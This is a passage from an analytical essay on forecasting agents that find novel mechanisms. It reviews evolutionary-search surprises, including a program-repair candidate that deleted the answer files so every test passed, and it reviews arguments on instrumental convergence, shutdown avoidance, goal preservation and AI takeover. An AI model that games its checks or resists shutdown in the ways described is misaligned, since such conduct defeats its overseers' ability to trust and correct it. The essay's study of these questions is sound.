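Here $q_i$ is the probability the predictor would give to option $a_i$ if the list were complete. If $r$ is 10%, the reserve adds 0.15 bits to the penalty whenever the agent picks a listed option. When the agent does something else, the penalty is 3.32 bits instead of infinite. If agents do something else one time in ten, the reserve accounts for 0.47 bits of the average penalty. Because the score is proper, a larger or smaller reserve would raise that average.

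But this penalty is the same whether the neighbour installs an air conditioner or moves into a cave, so the predictor gets credit only for expecting a surprise. It is also hard to prepare for "something else" without knowing whether it will be good or bad. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who anticipate discovering consequences they can't yet imagine, and who attach both a likelihood and a utility to those consequences. The model shows how to represent such an attitude, but not what the likelihoods and utilities should be. A predictor could estimate $r$ from how often similar agents have done something unlisted, but this helps less if the agent is much more capable than any of them.

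Describing an option to the predictor solves only part of the problem. A predictor who is told about the wet cloths can add them to the list and give them a sensible probability. It can also add the air conditioner after seeing the drawing, but will give it almost no probability because it looks useless. The predictor still needs to know the physics to correct that probability.

### Reverse Bayesianism

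When a new option appears, the predictor has to shift some probability to it from the old ones. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for doing this.

Under Bayes' rule, learning something usually eliminates possibilities. Suppose a predictor gives the hills 50%, the stream 30% and thicker walls 20%, and then learns that the stream has dried up. The hills rise to 71% and the walls to 29%, so the ratio between them is still 5 to 2. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, apply the same idea in the other direction. A new possibility takes probability from the old ones in proportion, so any two old possibilities $A$ and $B$ keep their ratio:

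$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(A)}{p_{\text{new}}(B)}=\frac{p_{\text{old}}(A)}{p_{\text{old}}(B)}$$

If the predictor learns about air conditioners and gives them 60%, the other three options fall to 20%, 12% and 8%.

Karni and Vierø's theory is about people's uncertainty over what their own acts will lead to. They define a state as a complete list of which consequence each act would have, so two acts and two possible consequences make four states. They distinguish three kinds of discovery, each of which changes the states differently:

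- People can discover a new consequence, as Europeans did when syphilis arrived after Columbus's voyages. With two acts and three consequences there are nine states, and the five new ones take probability from the old four in proportion.
- People can discover a new act, such as recording sound. With three acts and two consequences there are eight states. Each old state splits in two, depending on what the new act would lead to, and the two parts share its probability.
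- People can discover a new link between a known act and a known consequence. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the water, but the doctors didn't know how the disease spread. Learning this adds no states, but it gives some probability to states that previously had none.

Once the observer has seen the drawing, the air conditioner case is most like the yellow fever case. The observer can imagine building the device and can imagine a cool house, but thinks the first can't lead to the second. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, so the observer needs some other rule.

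Schipper notes two weaknesses in this one. It doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, so the predictor could have given air conditioners 6% instead of 60%. It also relies heavily on the old ratios just when the predictor has learned that the reasoning behind them was incomplete.

In his example, someone isn't sure which probabilities to use. They are 90% confident that two events are equally likely, and 10% confident that the first is twice as likely as the second. They always act on the view they are most confident in, so they treat the events as equally likely. Then they become aware of a new distinction. There are ten ways to extend the first view to cover it, each with 9% confidence, and only one way to extend the second, which keeps its 10%. They now act as if the first event were twice as likely, although they revised each view according to the rule.

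This example depends on the person acting on a single view. Someone who averaged the views would give the first event a probability of about 52% both before and after, so the ratio wouldn't change. The example therefore seems to count more against picking one view than against the rule.

The rule has two other problems when the predictor applies it to somebody else's choice. The first is that a new option may compete mainly with one of the old ones. Suppose the predictor thinks the neighbour is equally likely to move to the hills or to run the stream under the floor, and then realises that the neighbour could also run the stream through the walls. The predictor has good reason to split the 50% for the stream equally between the floor and the walls, but little reason to think the neighbour is less likely to move. Moving should then be twice as likely as using the floor, so the old ratio changes.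 A defender of the rule could reply that the original option was "use the stream", and that its ratio to moving hasn't changed. But then the result of applying the rule depends on how the predictor described the options.

The other problem is that new facts can bear on old options. Someone who learns how evaporation carries heat away may also decide that wet cloths work better than thick walls. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) loosen the rule so that a discovery can rule out states that people had thought possible, which covers the extreme case. Keeping the ratios is a reasonable default if the discovery is irrelevant to the old options. It is least reliable for unrecognisable options, because the predictor can't understand them without learning facts that may affect every other option on the list.

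### The circuit that picked up radio signals

Paul Layzell wanted a circuit that would oscillate 25,000 times a second without a capacitor, which engineers usually use to set an oscillator's rate. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes how he used an evolutionary algorithm, which scores a set of candidate designs, makes new ones by combining and randomly altering the best, and repeats the process many times. Each design connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches, and the algorithm tested it on the physical board instead of in a simulation.

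Oscillation almost never arises by chance in a network of transistors. Layzell therefore also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise, to give the search somewhere to start. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target rate.

Some other circuits scored well but didn't oscillate steadily. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. These signals were stable enough during each two-millisecond measurement to produce a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms.

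Other circuits also depended on their surroundings. Some stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while connected to the oscilloscope Layzell was using to measure them. Even the successful oscillators were hard to explain, because they didn't oscillate when he simulated them with all the stray capacitance he expected the real circuits to have.

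For an engineer, the radio was an overlooked option. Engineers know that computers emit radio waves and that a strip of metal can pick them up, so "it is receiving signals from the PCs" is enough to explain it to them. An engineer who saw only the wiring diagram would also have needed to know about the computers in the room and the resistance of the open switches. The grade of a surprise therefore depends partly on how much the description includes. Unlike the tenth-century observer, who lacks some laws of nature, the engineer with the diagram lacks a few facts about one laboratory.

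Bird and Layzell argue that this couldn't practically have happened in a simulation, because the programmer has to decide in advance which parts of the environment can affect the circuit. Nobody would have included the computers' radio emissions. That is plausible for radio waves, but simulations can also have novel mechanisms, because a program may allow things its author never intended.

### Other surprises from digital evolution

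In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected 32 accounts of evolutionary algorithms surprising the researchers who ran them. The collection shows that such surprises happen in many kinds of experiment, but it doesn't show how often, because they selected the accounts from 90 submissions. They also warn that the researchers' surprise can be hard to appreciate because results often seem obvious in hindsight.

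Many of these surprises were options the researchers had overlooked. One team searched for the fastest way for a simulated six-legged robot to walk, for every combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The search found a way to walk with no foot ever touching the ground, which the team had thought impossible. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. In another experiment, researchers disabled a robot's gripper so that it couldn't open or close, and expected that the arm could only push a box around. The search found a way of hitting the box that forced the gripper open and left the box wedged in it. In both cases, a person can understand the trick just by watching the robot.

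A 1997 class competition at the University of Texas is harder to classify. Students entered programs that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One program, trained by an evolutionary algorithm, won many games by immediately playing a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copies of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed.

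A predictor could at most have underrated the move, since it could list every legal move. But the way the move won was new, and a player looking only at the board would have thought it pointless. To foresee the win, the predictor also needed to know how the other students' programs stored the board. So a predictor can list every possible move in a game without knowing every way a move can win.

In the video game Q\*bert, a search found a sequence of actions that finished the first level without moving on to the next. The platforms blinked and the score kept rising, which raised the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. Lehman and colleagues report that even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug, and that its cause was still unknown. People accept that the sequence works because they have seen it work, just as the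 tenth-century observer would accept that the air conditioner works if someone switched it on.

### Blind search can find novel mechanisms

None of these algorithms understood what they had found. The one that produced Layzell's radio circuits contained no information about radio and kept the circuits only because they scored highly. A novel mechanism is therefore not by itself evidence that whatever found it is intelligent.

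How the agent found the mechanism matters more. In another experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit over 5,000 generations to tell two signals of different frequencies apart. The resulting circuit relied on parts that weren't connected to the rest. Blind search on this scale needs many easy trials and quick feedback. Someone cooling a house can't build thousands of random machines to see which work. If an agent's first attempt is a working air conditioner, it almost certainly knew some relevant facts or got the design from someone who did.

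### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The chess program AlphaZero makes moves that surprise even very strong players. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether grandmasters could learn the ideas behind such moves.

They represented a concept as a list of numbers, most of them zero, that picks out a pattern in the internal activity of AlphaZero's neural network. To find one, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a simple pattern that was consistently stronger in the preferred continuation. They kept a concept only if showing examples of it to another AI system helped that system play similar positions better, and if the concept contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games.

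Four leading grandmasters then took a test in three phases. They solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to some puzzles, and solved new ones. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the 2023 preprint of the study, gives the share of each player's answers that matched AlphaZero's:

| Player | Before seeing solutions | After seeing solutions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
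| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles across the three phases. The fourth player's scores are consistent with 6 and then 7 correct answers out of 16, a gain of one puzzle. All four also saw the solutions, and without an untaught player for comparison, we can't tell how much they would have improved through practice alone.

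In one of the published examples, most players would capture with a rook and continue attacking the black king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues say this slow plan is the only one that keeps an advantage, although it gives the opponent time to respond.

Every grandmaster knows that the queen can go to c1, but the move is underrated, and seeing it may not be enough to understand why it is good. With enough time, a grandmaster could work out why from the rules of chess. The tenth-century observer couldn't have worked out the boiling points of refrigerants from anything they knew, and would have had to do experiments. Schut and colleagues describe the concepts as knowledge that only the machine had, but they found that the concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in unusual ways, which is probably why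 people could learn them from a few examples.

### Should predictors expect novel mechanisms from advanced AI?

One argument for expecting unknown mechanisms is that some domains, such as human psychology, are rich and only partly understood. Stage magicians regularly produce effects that audiences can't explain, even though people in the audience have lived with human minds all their lives. An agent that learns more about such a domain than its observers know may find methods they can't evaluate.

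A second argument relies on history. People in the tenth or eighteenth century would have been wrong to think they knew every useful mechanism. It would be a remarkable coincidence if we were the first generation to know them all.

However, history is weaker evidence that a novel mechanism will appear in any particular case. Air conditioning is a memorable example because it was so new, but people still cool their houses with shade, thick walls and open windows. Most of the mechanisms people use on an ordinary day might be familiar to a visitor from the distant past. The new ones also took many people centuries of experiments to develop. An AI system that needed unknown facts about the physical world would have to do experiments too, which would take time and might give observers a chance to learn the same facts.

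The main counterargument is that physics and chemistry are well tested in everyday conditions. An agent can't get more energy out of a machine than goes into it, however clever the design. It can't turn lead into gold by a chemical reaction either, because chemical reactions leave atomic nuclei unchanged.

The laws of nature rule out some mechanisms but allow many that nobody has thought of. Layzell's radio and the tic-tac-toe program's distant move were both consistent with known physics, but the observers lacked facts about a circuit board and some students' programs. Confidence in these laws therefore gives us more reason to expect limits on what an agent can achieve than to expect that we can list every way it might achieve it.

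There is less to discover in narrow domains. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2022) found many correspondences between human chess concepts and the internal representations of AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game. This suggests that even an agent far stronger than any person may rediscover much of what people know when the rules are fixed and people have studied the game for centuries.

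But a domain may be less narrow than it looks. Arbital points out that every game and every computer is part of the real world, which is much more complicated than the game. The distant move in five-in-a-row won by making the opponents' programs run out of memory, which isn't part of the game. So an observer who relies on a domain being narrow needs to check that the agent can affect only what the rules describe.

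Designers can sometimes ensure that a system's mechanisms are known. Bird and Layzell say that constraining the evolutionary process would make evolved circuits easier to understand, but would lose the possible benefits of unconventional designs. Whether the extra predictability is worth that loss depends on what the circuit is for.

### Which predictions survive

A predictor cannot predict the exact act if it involves a mechanism they don't know, except by including it in a catch-all category such as "something else". They may still be able to predict the outcome. For example, someone who knows that a capable owner wants a cool house can expect the house to be cool without knowing how the owner will cool it.

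But it matters which outcome they predict. In one of the experiments that Lehman and colleagues collected, Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that jump. After some creatures had scored well just by being tall, he instead scored each creature by how high its initially lowest block rose above the ground. Some creatures then evolved a long pole with a heavy head, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times as high as before. Someone could have correctly predicted that the scores would rise and still have wrongly expected the creatures to jump.

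A novel mechanism can also produce an outcome that the predictor thought was out of reach, such as a robot walking without its feet touching the ground. A limit that rests on physical law is safer than one that rests on the predictor having failed to think of a way. For example, thermodynamics limits how much heat a machine can move out of a room at 24°C into air at 35°C for each unit of work. With temperatures measured from absolute zero, the limit is

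$$\frac{T_{\text{room}}}{T_{\text{outside}}-T_{\text{room}}}=\frac{297}{308-297}=27$$

An engineer in 1900 could have applied this limit to every air conditioner invented since, without knowing how any of them would work. But the limit holds only if the heat goes into the outside air. A machine that released the heat into a cold stream could exceed it without breaking any physical law, so the engineer would also need to know that there was no stream. In a simulation, even the laws may differ from the ones the predictor has in mind. When Robert Feldt evolved a system for braking aircraft on a carrier deck, the best-scoring solutions produced forces so large that the program's numbers overflowed and the program recorded a force of zero.

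Sometimes neither predicting outcomes nor knowing physical limits helps much. One algorithm for repairing faulty programs scored its candidates by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave every candidate full marks. Anyone who had predicted high scores would have been right, but the programs were still broken, and no law of physics prevents a program from deleting a file. It would have been more useful to know that the candidates had permission to delete the files, because the researchers could have removed that permission without predicting what any candidate would do.

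## What forecasters can infer from an agent's goals

To predict that a capable owner's house will be cool, a forecaster has to know that the owner wants it cool. But forecasters often know an agent's goals only in outline. They may know that a firm built a program to trade shares, for example, but not how the program weighs profit against risk.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how people could predict the behaviour of a superintelligent system. *Direct specification*, a set of study notes on his work, lists three grounds for such predictions:

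- Designers may give the agent a goal that it goes on pursuing, so a predictor who knows what the designers want can infer what the agent wants.
- Designers may create the agent from a human template, in which case it may inherit human motives.
- Some means are useful for a wide range of goals, so a predictor may be able to expect the agent to use them without knowing its goal.

Predicting an agent's behaviour from its design assumes that designers can give it the goal they intend. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys as well, and in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Predictions based on the researchers' aim would have been accurate during training but not afterwards. Thorstad thinks such errors become less likely as systems train on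 a broader range of situations, but he doesn't measure by how much.

Using a person's motives to predict what a copy of that person will do assumes that the copy keeps those motives, even if someone later makes it much more intelligent. Forecasters also have to know how a person with those motives would behave with abilities that nobody has ever had.

Forecasters can predict that an agent will use means that serve its goals without knowing where the agent came from, but they must assume that it plans well enough to notice which means would help. This method should therefore work better for smarter agents. However, a smarter agent may also know better means that the forecaster has never heard of, just as a forecaster in the tenth century would not have heard of air conditioners.

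### Useful means and likely choices

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals (things they want for their own sake) have reason to pursue some of the same means. Bostrom's examples are staying in existence, keeping one's goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. He also holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, a forecaster can infer little about what an agent wants from its intelligence alone, and convergence is one of the few remaining grounds for prediction. An article from IEET, a think tank, claims only that convergence makes a superintelligent system slightly more predictable.

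In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes the claim that having something would help an agent from the claim that trying to get it is the agent's best option. Being a billionaire might help Gallow, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time to him and he might fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by stopping to acquire resources. So a forecaster needs to know how the agent's other options compare, not just what would be useful to it.

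### An agent with random desires

To find out how much rationality alone can tell a predictor, Gallow imagines an agent whose desires are completely unknown. He gives each way the world could turn out (a "world") a random number for how much the agent wants it. The numbers have the same average for every world and are equally likely to fall above or below it by any given amount. Knowing one number doesn't help predict the others. The agent then maximises expected utility.

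Gallow says an agent is biased towards a choice if the probability of making it is greater than 1/N, where N is the number of options. There is never a bias in a one-off decision between two options, because random desires favour each option half the time.

With three or more options, the agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act with uncertain results is an average over several worlds, and averages tend to be close to the middle. An act that leads to one world for certain is more likely to be very good or very bad. It is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. If the random numbers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected utility of act $A$ has standard deviation

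$$\sigma_A=\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world $W$ if the agent performs $A$.

In Gallow's illustration, the agent has a 38% chance of choosing one act, a 33% chance of choosing another and a 29% chance of choosing the last. The following three acts would give those figures:

| What the act leads to | Standard deviation of its value | Chance that it is the best option |
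|---|---|---|
| One world for certain | 1.00σ | 38% |
| Either of two equally likely worlds | 0.71σ | 33% |
| Any of four equally likely worlds | 0.50σ | 29% |

Knowing this bias barely helps a forecaster predict a single decision. A forecaster who gave each of the three acts a probability of one third would have an average logarithmic penalty of 1.585 bits, compared with 1.576 bits for one who knew the true probabilities.

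The bias can be larger than this, but no act in a one-off decision can have more than a 50% chance of being best. To be best, an act has to beat every other option, and with random desires it beats any particular one only half the time. Gallow also proves a lower limit of $1/2^{n-1}$ for $n$ options, so every act has at least a 25% chance with three options and at least 12.5% with four.

When an agent has many options, each one can be unlikely even if the agent strongly favors some over others. Gallow points out that people asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

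### Decisions with several steps

Gallow's other two biases can be much larger. One is towards choices that leave more options open. Suppose an agent can take one of ten prizes, which appear one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a 90% chance that its favourite comes after the first day, so that it waits. The predictor can be fairly sure of the first move, but has only a 10% chance of naming the prize the agent will take.

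The other bias is towards keeping the agent's present desires. Suppose the agent will choose between $a$ and $b$, but can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose $a$. It can then reach three results: $a$ with its old desires, $b$ with its old desires, or $a$ with new ones. If each is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent keeps its desires two times out of three. With ten final options instead of two, it would keep them ten times out of eleven. Gallow expects the same reasoning to apply to many other decisions, though not all.

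These large figures depend on details such as whether waiting is free. The agent in the prize game pays nothing to wait, but even a small daily fee could make it take an early prize. Gallow also warns that a bias towards keeping choices open is not a bias towards survival. In one of his examples, an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent that is equally likely to prefer any plan will probably play.

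Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, improving technology or enhancing one's own thinking. Enhancement may even leave more to chance, because an agent can't easily foresee what it will choose once it thinks better. He concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating superintelligence. For example, an agent might find the future more predictable without people, but a plan to get rid of them would depend on their response, which is hard to predict.

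### The replies to Gallow's draft

One of several online critics of Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that his examples contain nothing like improving technology. The critic imagined an agent with a million steps, which could make small changes to the world throughout or improve its technology first and then make larger changes. The critic expected most random desires to favour improving the technology first.

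Gallow replied that he didn't know. More plans may start with a step that opens up further choices, which favours that step, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against them. He was confident only that, given any two complete plans, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. The reader answered that this could be true even if nearly all of the best plans started with technology. The reader is right, so the theorem about pairs of plans can't settle which first step is more likely.

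Other readers questioned the assumption that desires about different worlds are independent. Most agents would presumably place about the same value on two worlds that differ by one grain of sand.

Suppose an agent has two days to move a dial. It can push the dial by hand on both days and end at −1 or +1, or spend the first day building a motor and end at −10 or +10. If its desires about the four positions are independent, each position is equally likely to be its favourite, so it builds the motor half the time.

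Suppose the agent wants the dial as close as possible to some target, and every target between −20 and +20 is equally likely. The motor is better when the target is more than 5.5 from zero, so the agent builds it about 73% of the time. If the targets range only from −8 to +8, it builds the motor 31% of the time. The reader's intuition about technology therefore seems to hold for agents with far-reaching goals but not for those with modest ones, so a predictor needs some idea of which kind of agent it is.

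One reader went further and argued that the only non-arbitrary meaning of "random goal" is a goal drawn from the distribution that real training methods produce. Gallow replied that he was trying to interpret Bostrom charitably, and he asked critics to propose a better distribution. That is a fair reply in a debate with Bostrom, but someone predicting a real agent should use any available evidence about how it came to have its goals.

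### Is power a convergent means?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to state precisely what is true in the idea that most agents would seek power. He measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. He considers a random agent that is as likely to favour one outcome as another, could have any utility function, and almost certainly cares about something. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the agent's desires are independent.

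Tarsney proves that if one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1 and will accept some small risk to reach it.

These results roughly cover several of Bostrom's examples. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and let happen whatever would have happened if it had been destroyed, so survival rarely reduces the range of outcomes it can bring about. An agent can always ignore free information, so getting it doesn't reduce that range either.

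Tarsney's results are stronger than Gallow's partly because they let the agent reach the same outcome in different ways. Suppose one door leads to prize $x$, another leads to a choice between $x$, $y$ and $z$, and each prize is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. If the agent doesn't care which door it uses, the second door is better two times out of three, when its favourite is $y$ or $z$, and equally good when its favourite is $x$. If it tosses a coin when the doors are equally good, it takes the second door 83% of the time. Gallow allows the agent to care about the door as well, so getting $x$ through one door is a different outcome from getting $x$ through the other. If all four outcomes are equally likely to be its favourite, it takes the second door 75% of the time.

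Tarsney acknowledges that in real choices, one option rarely offers everything the other does and more, because most acts close off some possibilities. He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict a random agent's choices. His proof compares a position where the agent can rule out one outcome with a position where it can make one outcome more likely.

With ten possible outcomes, an agent in the first position picks one to eliminate, and each of the other nine then has a probability of 1/9. In the second position, it picks one to favour, which gets a probability of 3/12, while the others get 1/12 each. The table shows the chance of a good outcome for two kinds of agent:

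| | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent for whom only one outcome is bad** | 100% | 92% |
| **Agent for whom only one outcome is good** | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first position, and one that is hard to please prefers the second. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind is more common can't predict which position a randomly selected agent will choose.

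Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever an agent wants. Even then, an agent may not seek such power if its prospects are already very good or if trying would mean giving up too much. In a world with many competing agents, where none can get that much power and trying is risky, he thinks convergence may have relatively little predictive value.

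Except when the agent is certain to choose more power, Tarsney doesn't estimate how much more likely it is to do so. An estimate would require assumptions about how agents get their goals. He adds that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. This is a reasonable view of the risk, but a forecaster choosing between two possibilities could assign 50% to each without knowing anything about the agent.

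### Counting possible goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues published a theorem about power-seeking in 2021. Any assignment of rewards to an agent's possible states can be rearranged by swapping rewards between states. The theorem shows that, under certain conditions, among all the possible rearrangements, at least as many favour the act that keeps more options open as favour the alternative.

In a simple case, an agent can stay forever in any of five states, one of which is being shut down. Assume it cares only about the long run and a single state has the highest reward. If the rewards are shuffled among the states at random, the highest lands on shutdown one time in five, and the other four times the agent does better by avoiding shutdown.

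Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He imagines an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling moral values among these acts make something other than helping the most valuable, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably decent agent to harm her. The number of such shufflings is relevant only if the agent could easily have ended up with the shuffled values, which depends on its designers and training.

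Thorstad also describes a variation in which the single shutdown state becomes Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same reasoning from the theorem implies that most agents would choose to spend the rest of their existence there. Thorstad sympathises with the reply that a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them about equally, but he points out that this reply gives up the counting argument. The number of states then no longer matters, so it can't be a reason to expect the agent to avoid shutdown either.

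As with Gallow's independent desires, dividing the same possibilities more finely changes the forecast, even though the agent hasn't changed.

Thorstad's other main objection is that showing an agent would pursue some power does not show that it would permanently disempower everyone else. Many people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks total power over humanity. Tarsney also leaves open how far seeking power means taking it from others. In his example, several friends are ordering a pizza, and each would go along with whatever toppings another suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the order without taking any from the others.

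These objections leave open whether AI systems will seek power, but they show that the theorems provide little evidence about it without further premises, especially about how good designers are at giving systems the goals they intend. A forecaster who thinks designers often fail at this has more reason to worry about the goals a system might end up with instead.

### Forecasting a path and forecasting an end

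A forecaster may be able to predict where an agent will end up but not how it will get there. For example, a novice can expect a champion to win without being able to predict the champion's moves.

Suppose a forecaster describes a plan with ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier steps do. The chance that the whole plan happens is

$$0.8^{10}\approx 0.11$$

or 11%. Each step is likely, but the path as a whole is not.

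Now suppose a walker wants to reach a village on the other side of a mountain range. There are twenty paths, and each has a 10% chance of being clear of snow, independently of the others. The chance that at least one path is clear is

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$$

or 88%. Any particular path is probably blocked, but the walker will probably be able to get across.

This figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence. The same winter affects every path, so if one is blocked, the others are more likely to be blocked too. In every row of the next table, each path has a 10% chance of being clear:

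| How the winter affects the paths | Chance that at least one is clear |
|---|---|
| Each path is independent of the others | 88% |
| Mild and harsh winters are equally likely, and each path has an 18% chance in a mild one and 2% in a harsh one | 66% |
| One winter in five is mild enough for paths to clear, and each then has a 50% chance | 20% |
| All the paths are clear or all are blocked | 10% |

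Dependence can also help the walker. If the wind always clears exactly two of the twenty paths, each path can still have a 10% chance of being clear, and the walker can certainly get across. So a forecaster who knows only that each path has a 10% chance can conclude only that the chance of at least one being clear is between 10% and 100%.

The 88% chance of reaching the village applies only if the walker knows which paths are clear or can keep trying until one works. Even if the paths are independent, a walker who picks one at random and can't turn back has only a 10% chance, and a walker with time to try three has a 27% chance. The walker must also want to reach the village. If the chance of that is 30%, the forecast falls to 26%.

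The low figure for the ten-step plan can mislead too, because a capable agent may find another way when a step fails. If every step has a backup that also works 80% of the time, independently of the first attempt, each step succeeds 96% of the time and all ten succeed 66% of the time. The agent is still unlikely to follow the original plan exactly, but it will probably complete some version of it.

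Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, which Thorstad criticises, is a forecast of a path. It has six steps:

1. By 2070, it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Building well-aligned agents will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people.
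5. This will grow into the complete disempowerment of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith states each of the six steps on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, so we can multiply their probabilities. If each had a probability of 80%, the whole path would have a probability of 26%. Catastrophe is more likely than this path alone if it could also happen in other ways.

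An AI system could take power in many ways, but if they all require a system that wants power over people, the chance that any of them succeeds can't be higher than the chance that such a system exists. If that chance is 10%, listing more ways can't raise the total above 10%.

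## Calling a choice stupid or brilliant

A forecaster who has misjudged an agent's goals or abilities will see it make choices that look wrong. People often call such a choice stupid, or brilliant if it later turns out well. Both judgments depend as much on how the observer valued the options as on the agent.

Suppose a chess player gives up a rook, and an onlooker thinks a quiet pawn move was much better. The onlooker will call the sacrifice stupid if they trust their own judgement more than the player's. If they trust the player's judgement more, they will look for a reason they missed, and may call the move brilliant after finding it. A move the onlooker would have played too usually gets neither label, even if it is the best move on the board.

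### One move, two priors

Observers are rarely certain who sees more, but they can use Bayes' rule to work out what a strange move should do to their opinion. Suppose an agent stronger than the observer makes moves the observer would reject 10% of the time, and a weaker agent does so 40% of the time. If the observer was 90% sure that the agent was stronger, then after one such move the probability is

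$$\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{0.9\times 0.1+0.1\times 0.4}\approx 0.69$$

An observer who started at 20% ends up at 6%. The move is the same evidence for both observers, since it cuts each one's odds that the agent is stronger to a quarter of their previous value. But the first observer still thinks the agent probably sees more than they do, while the second is nearly certain the move was a blunder.

Judging the move itself takes another step, because strong players blunder and weak players stumble on good moves. Suppose that 80% of the rejected moves are good when the agent is stronger and 10% are good when it is weaker. The first observer should then give this move a 58% chance of being good, and the second should give it 14%. So even someone who still respects the agent has only a weak reason to call the move brilliant before seeing what it does. (If the observer is certain that the agent is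 stronger, the move can't change that opinion, and only its value is in doubt.)

The calculation also depends on the observer's skill. A novice might reject half of a champion's moves and half of a beginner's. Rejecting a move then gives the novice no evidence about which player they are watching.

### Evidence that separates depth from blunder

The result of the game is the most obvious further evidence. Suppose a stronger agent wins 80% of its games after a move like this and a weaker one wins 30%. A win then raises the first observer's probability that the agent is the stronger one from 69% to 86%, but raises the second observer's only from 6% to 14%. A loss lowers the first observer's probability to 39%. One result is weak evidence if luck plays a large part, or if a hundred other moves also affected it.

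Repetition helps to rule out a slip. An agent that makes the same choice whenever the situation recurs probably values that option more than the observer does, but it could be wrong every time. A program without randomness repeats its blunders as reliably as its good moves, so the observer shouldn't divide the odds by four again each time the program repeats a move in the same position. The outcomes of the repeated choices are more informative than their number.

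Observers can test a supposed reason for a choice by changing the conditions. If a chess player gave up a rook because this allowed a forced checkmate, adding a pawn that prevents the mate should make the player keep the rook. If the player gives it up anyway, the mate wasn't the reason. Observers can rarely run this test on a person in the middle of a game, but they can give a program as many altered positions as they like.

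### AlphaGo's move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Most professionals would not have considered this move. Of the two English-language commentators, Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, found it very strange, and Chris Garlock thought it was a mistake. Redmond later called it creative and unique.

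David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, reported that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. The estimate came from a part of the program trained on about 30 million moves from human games. Like Maia's forecasts in chess, it was a prediction about people, and it would have been just as low for many terrible moves. AlphaGo played the move because its search rated the move as more likely to win than the alternatives.

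AlphaGo's victory doesn't show that move 37 won the game. An Younggil, a professional who analysed the game, called the move rare and intriguing. He also thought Lee's reply was exquisite and that control of the game changed hands several times before the endgame. The moves he called brilliant were 151, 157 and 159.

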